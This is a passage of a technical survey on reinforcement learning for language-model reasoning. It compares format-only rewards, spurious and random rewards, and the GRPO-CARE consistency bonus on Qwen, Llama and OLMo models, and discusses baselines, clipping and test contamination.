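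The largest difference between format-only training and RENT was on AIME with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 11.0% before training, 15.6% after format-only training and 27.0% with RENT. In other cases, format accounted for most of the gain. On GPQA, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rose from 22.5% to 34.0% with the format reward and to 40.0% with RENT, so the format reward alone produced about two-thirds of the improvement. The starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that many responses had no readable answer.

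The comparison is limited because, except on GSM8K, the models trained on the same questions they were tested on, though without the answers. RENT's confidence reward can push a model toward a particular answer to each question, whereas a format reward treats all validly formatted answers alike. RENT therefore had more opportunity to adapt to the test.

On GSM8K, which has separate training questions, RENT beat the format reward for only three of the six models, by 9.9 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct and at most 1.0 for the other two. It trailed by 0.2 to 0.7 points for the remaining three. Most of the models already scored above 74%, so there was less to gain, but the evidence that RENT improves reasoning on new questions is weaker than the count of 25 out of 30 suggests.

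### One training example

Wang, Yang and colleagues applied the same control to a more surprising result. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on a single problem, copied to fill each batch of 128. Training on one geometry problem raised the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% after training on 1,209 problems.

"Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example" tested the role of format mainly with a problem about wind pressure on a sail. The model could already do most of the problem and usually needed only to calculate the cube root of 2,048 correctly. The reference answer was 12.8, although the exact value is closer to 12.7. This problem seems unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics, so format correction is an obvious explanation for the gains from training on it.

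In the format-only runs, a response received a reward of 1 if the grader could extract any answer from it. The table compares these runs with the correctness runs.

| Training problems | Reward | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| 1 | Format only | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| 1 | Correctness | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| 1,209 | Format only | 65.0 | 28.7 |
| 1,209 | Correctness | 73.6 | 35.9 |

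The format reward recovered 67% of the average gain when training on one problem and 61% when training on 1,209. Both figures are well below the 91% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although the models belong to the same family. The smaller model trained for up to 2,000 steps, which gave the correctness reward more time to outperform the format reward, and the average includes harder benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues then looked for correct answers that the grader might have missed. They had another language model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each MATH-500 response contained the correct answer, boxed or not. The table shows the results, in percentages, over the course of the run trained on the sail problem with a correctness reward.

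| Training step | Responses with a box | Correct according to the grader | Correct according to QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6 | 36.0 | 35.8 |
| 20 | 83.6 | 53.8 | 57.2 |
| 60 | 97.4 | 69.8 | 70.6 |
| 500 | 96.6 | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| 1,860 | 94.2 | 74.0 | 74.6 |

Before training, the judge found no more correct answers than the grader did, so the model wasn't solving problems and then leaving out the box. In many cases it probably started repeating itself and never reached an answer. Training taught it to finish its solutions, which makes it more useful even if its mathematics is no better. "Format correction" therefore means something different here than in Lyu's comparisons, where a more lenient parser removed much of the apparent gain.

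Nearly nine-tenths of the gain on MATH-500 came in the first 60 steps, while boxed responses were becoming more common. Accuracy then rose by another 4.2 points while the share of boxed responses fell slightly. This later rise and the 7.4-point gap between the correctness and format-only runs support the claim that training on one example does more than correct the format.

The size of that extra gain is uncertain. The researchers selected the checkpoint with the best test average, which tends to inflate scores. The software also saved trained models in a 32-bit format, while the original model used a 16-bit one. Saving the untrained model in the 32-bit format raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 39.6% and its average from 17.6% to 19.6%. With this higher baseline, format's share of the one-example gain falls from 67% to 62%.

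The choice of example also mattered. Training on either of two other problems, one in number theory and one in algebra, reached only 64.0% on MATH-500, no better than format-only training. Training on one problem with a correct answer can therefore improve accuracy beyond what format training achieves, but it doesn't always.

Wang and colleagues also trained the model with no reward, using only the entropy loss, a term in the training objective that encourages the model to vary its choice of tokens. After 20 steps, MATH-500 accuracy had risen to 63.4%, almost as high as with a format reward. The researchers suspect that this also corrected the format, perhaps because more varied choices broke the repetition. With further training, the outputs became random and accuracy fell to zero.

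## Spurious Rewards: the same format reward on different model families

Qwen2.5-Math models improve under many different rewards, even random ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a format reward and four others on ten models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The format reward raised the scores of Qwen models but generally did not help the others. Later work disputes how much the Qwen models really improved, and why.

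### Five rewards for one model

Spurious Rewards trained each model with GRPO on DeepScaleR problems, with 16 responses per question and no KL penalty. Every reward was either 0 or 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and the table gives its gains after 300 steps, in percentage points.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | Its answer matches the reference | +29.1 |
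| Majority labels | Its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | Its answer matches a common wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | A virtual coin lands heads | +21.4 |
| Format | It contains at least one box that isn't empty | +13.8 |

The 2026 conference abstract of *Spurious Rewards* repeats the gains for random rewards and true labels.

The format reward produced the smallest gain, 47% of the gain from true labels. Xin and colleagues' stricter format reward recovered about 90% of the gain on the same base model and test.

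The length of training may also matter. Shao and colleagues break down the results by problem at step 150, when the format-trained model scored 71.4% and the model trained on true labels scored 78.2%. The format-trained model's gain was 76% of the gain from true labels. By step 300, its score had fallen to about 63%. The size of this decline is uncertain, because Graphcore Research's summary of the work, *Spurious Rewards*, reports that an early blog post by the team gave a gain of only 16.4 points at step 150.

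A decline is plausible because a format reward doesn't depend on accuracy. If 15 of 16 responses have a box, the one without it gets an advantage of −3.87 and the rest get +0.26, whether their answers are right or wrong.

Incorrect labels worked better than the format reward. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer, so they reward reasoning that is mostly sound. A response also needs a readable answer to match any label, so the incorrect-label reward partly teaches format too.

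On AIME 2024, the format reward raised the score by 10.3 points and true labels raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the models' release, true labels had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### Llama and OLMo models

The next table compares the format reward's effect on five of the ten models. OLMo2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and its SFT version has had supervised fine-tuning on instructions. The middle columns give percentages that describe the models before training.

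| Model | MATH-500 score | Responses containing code | Effect of the format reward on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 65.0 | Gain of 13.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 92.2 | Clear gain |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 0 | No gain |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0 | 0 | Little change |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4 | 98.0 | Loss |

GRPO with true labels improved all five models, so the Llama and OLMo models could learn in this setup, but they didn't learn anything useful from the format reward.

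One possible reason is that a model that already boxes its answers gets almost no signal from this reward. Another possible reason is that the system prompt for the Qwen2.5-Math models included an instruction to box the answer, while the other models received only the question. A model that never writes a box gets a reward of 0 every time, so its advantages are all zero. But Qwen2.5-7B also received only the question and still improved, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

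Format rewards can also help models outside the Qwen family. Xin and colleagues' format-only training improved Mathstral and the Llama-based OctoThinker. Both had extra training in mathematics, unlike the general-purpose Llama and OLMo models in Spurious Rewards.

### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues trace much of the Qwen2.5-Math gain to a behavior the model already had, which they call code reasoning. In 65% of its responses to MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and then generated the output itself, because it had no way to run the code. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without.

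Under every reward except the random one, the share of responses with code rose to about 90% in the first 15 steps. Under the random reward, it rose more gradually, to 95.6%. With true labels, the share later fell as the model became better at reasoning in words.

The next table groups the 500 test problems by whether the model used code before and after 150 steps of training with the format reward.

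| Before training | After training | Problems | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 314 | 191 | 212 |
| Code | Words only | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Words only | Code | 152 | 36 | 119 |
| Words only | Words only | 23 | 13 | 21 |

The model solved 110 more problems after training, and 83 of them come from the row where it switched from words to code. This is only a correlation. Qwen2.5-Math models often repeat themselves, but responses with code tend not to. Rewarding responses in which no string appeared more than ten times also raised their scores. The early improvement could therefore be due to more code, less repetition or more finished answers.

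To test whether code was a cause, Shao and colleagues made the model start each response with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised the score on MATH-500 from 49.4% to 64.4%, a slightly larger gain than 300 steps of training with the format reward produced. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding the word "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, and after 20 steps more than 99% of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses contained code.

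The most direct test of the format reward was a gated version that gave 1 only to responses with a box and without the word "python". Under this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving. Because the restriction discourages code, the model's best method, the loss of code could have canceled out a benefit from better formatting. However, true labels still helped under the same restriction, and incorrect labels still helped on MATH-500. The format reward seems to have helped this model mainly by encouraging code.

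For OLMo2-7B-SFT, the restriction had the opposite effect. This model used code in 98% of its responses, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of the rest. The ordinary format reward lowered its accuracy, while the version that excluded code raised it by 8.9 points.

Changes in code use don't explain every gain from the format reward. Qwen2.5-7B is more accurate without code, and rewards based on true, majority and incorrect labels all reduced its use of code. The researchers don't list the format reward as having this effect, although it clearly improved the model. That gain may have come from finished and readable answers.

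### What clipping explains

A format reward can make code more common when responses that use code earn the reward more often than those that don't. Suppose three of four responses use code and end with a boxed answer, while the fourth reasons in words and never reaches an answer. GRPO gives each of the three code responses an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth an advantage of −1.73. Training then reinforces code, even though the reward depends only on the box.

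A random reward can't work this way. It is the only reward in the comparison whose advantages don't depend on what the model writes, as Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the study, notes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. Most of the model's responses use code, so code responses get most of the random rewards but also most of the penalties, and on average the two cancel.

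Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to clipping. GRPO collects a batch of responses and updates the model several times on it, eight times in this study. After the first update, a token's ratio $\rho$ (its current probability divided by its original one) can move away from 1. Clipping blocks any push further outside the band, here from 0.8 to 1.2, but leaves a push back toward it in place. With random rewards, the average update for a token is:

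$$\text{average update}=\mu\times\begin{cases}+\nabla\rho & \text{if }\rho<1-\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{if }1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le1+\varepsilon\\ -\nabla\rho & \text{if }\rho>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

Here $\nabla\rho$ is the direction that makes the token more likely, $\mu$ is a positive number and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

This rule treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.85 gets an upward push if it falls below 0.68, but it can never get the downward push, because its probability would have to exceed 1.02. A token with a probability of 0.02 gets the downward push as soon as it passes 0.024. Over many updates, likely tokens gain probability and it is hard for unlikely ones to catch up, which strengthens the model's existing habits. This helps only if those habits lead to correct answers, as writing code does for Qwen2.5-Math.

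The experiments partly support this account. With clipping, random rewards raised both the use of code and the score on MATH-500. The researchers then removed clipping in three ways. Two gave the model only one update per batch, so that $\rho$ was always 1, and the third deleted clipping from the code. None of the three reliably improved the model on average, but results with the third varied widely, and some runs reached high accuracy by chance.

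The frequency of random rewards mainly affected how quickly the model improved. Even when each response had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a reward, so that about 98% of groups produced no update, the model eventually improved by a similar amount.

The explanation about code is relevant to a format reward, but the one about clipping is mostly unnecessary. The reward already provides a learning signal when only some responses in a group have a box, and clipping has no effect when all of them do. Clipping might still strengthen existing behaviors in mixed groups, but Xin and colleagues' run without clipping suggests that it isn't needed for a gain.

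### Was the starting score too low?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including this one and the study of training on one example. They argue that most of the seven understate the models' performance before training, compared with the developers' own figures or standardized evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when evaluated properly.

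Several changes can raise the starting score without training: a better prompt, a better parser, the recommended sampling temperature, a sufficient length limit, and worked examples in the prompt. If a format reward only achieves what these changes would, it has saved the user some effort with the prompt but hasn't improved the model's reasoning.

Graphcore Research gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B a starting score of 64.3% on MATH-500 instead of 49.4%, a gap of about 15 points. The format-trained model reached 63.2%, so its gain would disappear if measured from this higher start. The model trained on true labels reached 78.5% and would still have gained about 14 points. This adjustment is rough because it corrects only the untrained model's score, and a better prompt or parser might raise the trained models' scores as well.

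The Spurious Rewards team responded with further experiments in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, which maintains that their results hold across several prompts. But the experiments also show how sensitive the starting score is to the prompt. The table gives the untrained model's accuracy on MATH-500 and the share of its responses that the grader could parse, both in percent.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Parsable responses |
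|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo's | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| *A Sober Look*'s | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| Latin placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1 |

Qwen's default prompt and SimpleRL-Zoo's contain the same request to reason step by step and box the answer. The default puts it in the system prompt, before the question, and SimpleRL-Zoo puts it after the question. Moving the request after the question and using a generic system prompt raised accuracy by 13.8 points, exactly as much as training with the format reward. Prompting with meaningless Latin text raised accuracy even more, although Spurious Rewards notes that other randomly chosen prompts don't always help.

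Parsing explains only part of these differences. The "Math Problem:" prompt produced fewer parsable responses than the default but more correct answers, so it evidently changes how the model works on the problem as well as how it presents the answer.

After training, the models that used the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts reached similar scores, so the team's claim that the results hold across prompts is fair for final scores. The measured gain is much smaller with a good prompt, though, because the model starts higher. Chandak and colleagues have the better case on the format reward, because its whole gain on MATH-500 is no larger than the effect of moving one instruction. Their objection is weaker for true labels.

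### Memorized test problems

Even an accurate starting score may be a poor measure of reasoning if the model has seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could reproduce the rest word for word. The table shows the percentage of problems on which each model succeeded.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
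|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems. Its pretraining data must have included many of these problems, probably with solutions.

To see whether spurious rewards work on new problems, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions that need five or ten steps to evaluate. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of each length and held back 300 for testing. Rewards based on the correct value steadily improved performance. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

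The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers, while the random reward was all or nothing. Besides differing in novelty, long arithmetic leaves less room for a choice of strategy than competition mathematics does, so a reward that only changes the model's approach may help less.

Wu and colleagues' explanation applies to a format reward, although they did not test one. They found that the model already assigned high probability to the correct answers in MATH-500, but low probability to the required answer format. Once it learned the format, it could produce the answers it had memorized. They attribute the small, unstable gains from spurious rewards on the five-step arithmetic problems to format learning. These gains faded on the ten-step problems.

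Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar benchmark problems, which is evidence that it wasn't only repeating stored answers. But when they put the same problems in a different story, the model stopped using code. In Interconnects, Lambert infers that Alibaba may have trained the model on problems with the same wording and different numbers, which would come close to training on the test set.

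Memorization is unlikely to explain the entire effect of format. In Xin and colleagues' study, format-only training also recovered most of the correctness gain on AIME 2025, Minerva Math and LiveMathBench, where Wu and colleagues found almost no verbatim recall. Contamination is better treated as a reason to distrust the size of a gain on MATH-500 than as proof that format had no effect.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for signs of memorization inside the model. After training with spurious rewards, Qwen2.5's perplexity on the answer fell, meaning it assigned the answer a higher probability, but its modeling of the question became less coherent. The researchers used path patching, which swaps internal activations between runs to find which parts affect the output, and identified a set of layers that they believe retrieves memorized solutions and bypasses reasoning.

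The choice of questions weakens this conclusion. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. That group would also include questions the model first got wrong because it repeated itself, didn't box its answer or reasoned badly in words. The internal changes may be real, but this selection can't establish that memorization caused all the new correct answers.

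### A challenge to the clipping account

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, question both clipping and contamination as explanations. They derive a limit on how much clipping can change the training objective under random rewards, and conclude that clipping gives the model no meaningful signal about which answers are better. Clipping does reduce entropy, which makes the model more certain of its usual choices but not necessarily more accurate.

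Like Shao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues find that clipping concentrates probability on what the model already tends to do, and both groups accept that this may or may not help. The two groups disagree on whether clipping causes the gain. Chen and colleagues say it doesn't, and propose that the benefit depends on how the random rewards happen to be distributed between correct and incorrect responses.

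Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, Alibaba's reasoning model, which contamination of Qwen2.5-Math can't explain. Shao and colleagues found no such gain for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The disagreement may come from the choice of models, since Chen and colleagues included distilled models, which had already been trained on another model's reasoning. They also cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes reduced accuracy.

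Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in their June 2025 abstract, but their February 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation. The cause of the random-reward gains remains unsettled, because results varied widely between runs without clipping. This dispute matters less for the format reward, since a check for boxes provides a signal of its own.

### What a fair test of a format reward needs

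A developer who wants to know whether a format reward improves reasoning should start by comparing runs with the format reward alone, the accuracy reward alone, and both. *Spurious Rewards* includes the first two but not the usual combination, so it can't show whether that combination is better than accuracy alone. The paper's conference summary also recommends random or incorrect rewards as controls, which can reveal gains that come from the training algorithm or the model's existing habits.

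The test should cover several model families, including at least one that has trouble with the format and one that already follows it. Shao and colleagues also tested two published methods, training on one example and rewarding agreement with the majority vote, on a range of models. Both worked well on Qwen but often failed on other models. Results from two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math are not independent evidence, because Alibaba trained both on the same data and they tend to respond in the same ways.

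Each untrained model needs a well-chosen prompt, a suitable length limit and a parser that finds its answers. The developer should choose the prompt on separate problems and then evaluate the trained models the same way. Otherwise, the measured gain from training may come from making up for a bad prompt, or the untrained model may have an advantage that the trained models lacked.

Finally, the test problems should be new to the model. Contests held after the model's release are suitable but have few problems, and Shao and colleagues warn that differences of less than about 2 points on AIME may not be meaningful even after averaging eight attempts per problem. A program can generate thousands of problems at a chosen difficulty, although success on generated arithmetic problems may not carry over to other kinds of mathematics.

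## GRPO-CARE: rewarding reasoning that makes the answer likely

Accuracy and format rewards don't penalize a correct answer that contradicts the reasoning before it. *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge et al., 2025) found many such mismatches after plain GRPO training on video questions. It added a bonus for correct answers to which a second copy of the model assigns a high probability given the same reasoning. Accuracy and consistency both rose, but much of the improvement came from dropping the KL penalty.

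### Right answers after the wrong reasoning

One test question in the GRPO-CARE paper asks what the person in a golf video should do next. In its reasoning, the GRPO-trained model suggests moving the ball to the tee, but it answers that the person should hit the ball with the club. The ball is already on the tee, so the answer fits the video better than the reasoning does.

Such mismatches arise especially easily in multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the right option after faulty reasoning, as Wang, Xu and colleagues point out in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025).

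Chen and colleagues measured how often reasoning and answers disagree by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judge whether the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer. After plain GRPO training, the reasoning met this standard in 57.9% of responses. The other 42.1% may include vague or incomplete reasoning as well as contradictions like the golf example. The *Responsible NLP Checklist* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) for the paper states that the study used no human annotators, so these rates depend on GPT-4.1's judgment.

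The researchers say that GRPO often makes reasoning less coherent, but their ablations don't give a consistency rate for the untrained model. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) provides better support. It also found that plain GRPO raised accuracy while reducing agreement between reasoning and answer.

Chen and colleagues blame the KL penalty as well as the accuracy reward. The penalty applies to every token, and the reasoning is usually much longer than the answer. In a response with 190 tokens of reasoning and 10 of answer, 95% of the penalized tokens are reasoning. Training can therefore change the answer while the reasoning stays close to what the original model would have written. In the golf example, the first steps of the reasoning resemble the original model's.

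### When reasoning and answer get opposite advantages

In *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured inconsistency in GRPO in a different way and found a figure of about 25%. They sampled four pieces of reasoning for each question, then four answers from each piece. They calculated each answer's advantage from all 16 rewards. For the advantage of each piece of reasoning, they compared the average reward of its four answers with the averages for the other three pieces.

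They counted an answer as inconsistent if its advantage had the opposite sign from that of its reasoning. With $K$ pieces of reasoning and $M$ answers to each, the rate is:

$$\text{inconsistency rate}=\frac{1}{KM}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[A(\text{reasoning}_i)\,A(\text{answer}_{i,j})<0\right]$$

The rate was 25.65% when the model predicted the path of a robot arm and 24.83% when it located objects in images. A rate this high can occur without any contradiction in the text, as in this example with rewards of 0 or 1:

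| Reasoning | Rewards for its four answers | Average | Sign of its advantage | Answers with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | + | 1 |
| B | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | + | 2 |
| C | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | − | 1 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | − | 0 |

Four of the 16 answers, or 25%, have the opposite sign. Reasoning A usually leads to a correct answer, but one of its samples was wrong. The 25% measures how poorly a single answer represents the quality of the reasoning before it, and calculating it doesn't require reading the reasoning. The 42.1% comes from GPT-4.1's judgments about the meaning of the text, so the two percentages measure different things.

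The prompts for these two tasks also instructed the model not to state an answer or conclusion in its reasoning. The reasoning therefore left much of the answer open, which probably made the four answers more varied.

The rate still points to a problem with plain GRPO, which samples one answer per piece of reasoning. If reasoning A happens to produce its one wrong answer, training makes the whole response less likely. Wang and colleagues address this by averaging over several answers to each piece of reasoning instead of rewarding consistency. After training on mathematics problems with four answers to each of four pieces of reasoning, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 70.6% on GSM8K, compared with 65.1% using 16 separate responses and 62.5% using four.

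### How GRPO-CARE calculates the bonus

GRPO-CARE generates one answer for each piece of reasoning, as usual. It first gives each response an accuracy reward and a format reward, then selects the responses whose accuracy reward is at least the group's average. The threshold can't fall below 0.1, so the method selects no responses when every answer in a group is wrong. If accuracy rewards can only be 0 or 1, it selects exactly the correct responses.

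Next, a reference model receives the question and the reasoning from each selected response. It doesn't write anything. The method reads off the probability that this model assigns to each token of the answer and takes the average:

$$p_g=\frac{1}{|a_g|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a_g|}\pi_{\phi}\left(a_{g,i}\mid x,\tau_g,a_{g,<i}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question with its video, $\tau_g$ is the reasoning in response $g$, $a_g$ is its answer and $\pi_\phi$ is the reference model. Reasoning that supports the answer should make the answer more probable. The method caps $p_g$ at 0.95 so that the trained model gets no extra reward for raising it further.

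A response qualifies for the bonus if its capped likelihood is no more than 0.01 below the average for the selected responses. The total reward is:

$$R_g=r_{\text{accuracy}}+r_{\text{format}}+0.5\times r_{\text{accuracy}}\times\mathbf{1}[\text{qualifies}]$$

The reward is gated, so a wrong answer can't earn the bonus however well the reasoning supports it. Without the gate, the model could increase its reward by giving wrong answers that are consistent with its reasoning.

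Suppose a group has three correct responses and one wrong one, all in the right format. The reasoning in the third response supports a different option from the one it gives as its answer.

| Response | Likelihood after the cap | Bonus | Total reward | Advantage | Advantage without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct | 0.95 | 0.5 | 2.5 | +0.82 | +0.58 |
| 2, correct | 0.90 | 0.5 | 2.5 | +0.82 | +0.58 |
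| 3, correct | 0.40 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | +0.58 |
| 4, wrong | Not calculated | 0 | 1.0 | −1.63 | −1.73 |

The average likelihood is 0.75, so the threshold is 0.74 and the first two responses qualify. Training no longer reinforces the third response but doesn't discourage it either. If the fourth response had also been correct and earned the bonus, the third would have had an advantage of −1.73.

The bonus has no effect when only one response in the group is correct. That response sets the average by itself, so it always qualifies, even if its reasoning contradicts its answer. Its total reward rises from 2 to 2.5, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages remain +1.73 and −0.58. The method therefore can't correct mismatches between reasoning and answer on questions the model rarely gets right.

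The reference model starts as a copy of the model in training and follows it slowly. Every 10 steps, its parameters become 99.5% of their old values plus 0.5% of the current values from the model in training. After 1,000 steps, the original parameters still have a weight of about 61%. The reference model can thus pick up some of the improvements, such as better object recognition, without following every fluctuation. GRPO-CARE uses the reference model only to calculate the bonus and removes the KL penalty from the objective.

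### Results on SEED-Bench-R1

Chen and colleagues tested the method on SEED-Bench-R1, their benchmark of first-person videos. Each question gives a goal and asks which action should come next. The correct answer is what the person did next in the full video, and the wrong options are other actions from the same video. A program can easily check the answer, but it may mark a sensible alternative as wrong.

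The benchmark has three levels of difficulty. Level 1 has 2,432 questions about household tasks, with videos from the same source as the training set. Level 2 has 923 questions about similar tasks in unfamiliar kitchens. Level 3 has 1,321 questions that also cover hobbies, recreation and work. An earlier paper on the benchmark, *Exploring the Effect of Reinforcement Learning on Video Understanding* (2025), noted that GRPO produced reasoning without logical coherence.

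The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the benchmark's kitchen videos and compared plain GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 of the training questions. They fine-tuned on reasoning written by the same model and by a 72-billion-parameter version of it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 40.1 | 31.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46.2 | 46.3 | 42.7 |
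| Plain GRPO | 52.3 | 53.2 | 46.7 |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.4 |

GRPO-CARE improved on plain GRPO by 3.8 to 6.7 points. Within Level 3, the gain was largest for work (9.1 points) and hobbies (7.5), the subjects least like the training videos. The share of responses that GPT-4.1 judged consistent rose from 57.9% to 82.4%.

The model trained on SEED-Bench-R1 also beat the untrained one on six other video benchmarks, by 1.5 to 6.2 points. The paper doesn't report results for plain GRPO on these benchmarks, so the gains may come from reinforcement learning in general. In another run, Chen and colleagues used the training data from Video-R1, an earlier project that combined fine-tuning with a reward for using the order of events. GRPO-CARE scored higher than Video-R1 on four of the six benchmarks, tied on one and lost on one. This is a good result for a simpler recipe, but the two projects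 differed in too many ways to attribute it to the bonus.

### Separating the bonus from the missing KL penalty

GRPO-CARE removes the KL penalty and adds a bonus, so the most informative ablation is the run that only removes the penalty. The next table compares that run with other versions of the penalty and the bonus. All figures are in percent.

| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Consistency |
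|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, with KL penalty | 52.3 | 53.2 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| KL penalty relative to a slowly updated model | 54.7 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 60.0 |
| The same, for high-accuracy responses only | 55.1 | 53.8 | 49.2 | 61.7 |
| The same, with separate penalties for reasoning and answer | 54.8 | 54.9 | 47.5 | 76.8 |
| No KL penalty | 55.4 | 54.4 | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| No KL penalty, bonus proportional to likelihood | 56.6 | 55.5 | 50.6 | 80.3 |
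| No KL penalty, bonus if the reference model's own answer is correct | 55.2 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 86.4 |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 82.4 |

Removing the penalty accounts for 4.6 of the 6.7 points gained on Level 3 and 12.1 of the 24.5 points gained in consistency. The bonus then adds 1.6, 2.6 and 2.1 points on Levels 1, 2 and 3, and another 12.4 points in consistency. Many recipes now omit the penalty already, and developers who use them should expect only the gains from the bonus.

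The accuracy gain is about 91 of the 4,676 questions. It appears at all three levels, which makes pure chance less likely, but each result comes from a single run without error bars, according to the checklist. The sampling error of one Level 3 score is about 1.4 points, before counting variation between training runs. The evidence for greater consistency is much stronger than the evidence for greater accuracy. No run combines the bonus with the KL penalty, so it is unclear whether the bonus would work in a recipe that keeps the penalty.

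Consistency and accuracy don't always rise together. In the version with the highest consistency, 86.4%, the reference model wrote its own answer from the trained model's reasoning, and the bonus was based on whether that answer was correct. At every level, this version was less accurate than the run with no penalty and no bonus, by 0.2 to 1.9 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of sampling a new answer. Separate KL penalties for reasoning and answer also raised consistency well above plain GRPO, but did little for accuracy on Level 3.

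GRPO-CARE uses an all-or-nothing bonus rather than a proportional one so that the model doesn't optimize for small differences in an imperfect likelihood. It beat the proportional version by 2.8 points on Level 3. But a threshold can also magnify small differences. If four correct responses have likelihoods of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85, the threshold is about 0.88 and only the last response misses the bonus. Its advantage is −1.73, although its reasoning may be sound.

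### What a high likelihood can miss

The simplest way to make an answer likely is to state it in the reasoning. Suppose a model argues that the golfer must first move the ball, then adds that the answer is to hit it with the club. A reference model continuing this text will probably repeat the stated answer, so that answer has a high likelihood even though the argument supports a different one.

In a group of four correct responses, one might name the answer in its reasoning and have a likelihood of 0.95, while the other three give good reasons without naming it and have likelihoods of 0.85. Only the first would earn the bonus, and training would make the other three less likely. The cap at 0.95 doesn't prevent this. GPT-4.1's verdicts may not reveal it either, since a judge could accept a stated conclusion as support. Some of the rise to 82.4% may come from the model naming its answer more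 often. A useful check would be to calculate the likelihood after removing any sentence that names the answer, but the ablations include no such run.

The question itself can also make an answer likely. If the reference model can answer from the video alone, every correct response will have a high likelihood whatever its reasoning. Comparing responses within a group reduces this problem, because they share the same question and would usually all earn the bonus. But the bonus then doesn't encourage better reasoning.

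Another weakness is that the reference model shares many of the trained model's errors, because both start from the same weights and the reference model moves toward the trained one throughout training. If both mistake a pan for a plate, reasoning based on that mistake can still make the correct option likely. The accuracy gate excludes wrong answers, but it can't detect false statements that lead to a right one. A reference model from another family would probably share fewer of these errors, though it might also be less familiar with the trained model's writing style.

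Wang and colleagues independently tested GRPO-CARE on robot-arm paths, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Its results hardly differed from those of plain GRPO. The table gives four measures of distance from the correct path, so lower is better.

| Method | Fréchet distance | Hausdorff distance | Root mean square error | Endpoint distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 188.0 | 172.6 | 140.8 | 142.7 |
| GRPO-CARE | 188.2 | 170.8 | 139.8 | 144.9 |
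| Several answers per piece of reasoning | 151.1 | 138.3 | 111.6 | 120.6 |

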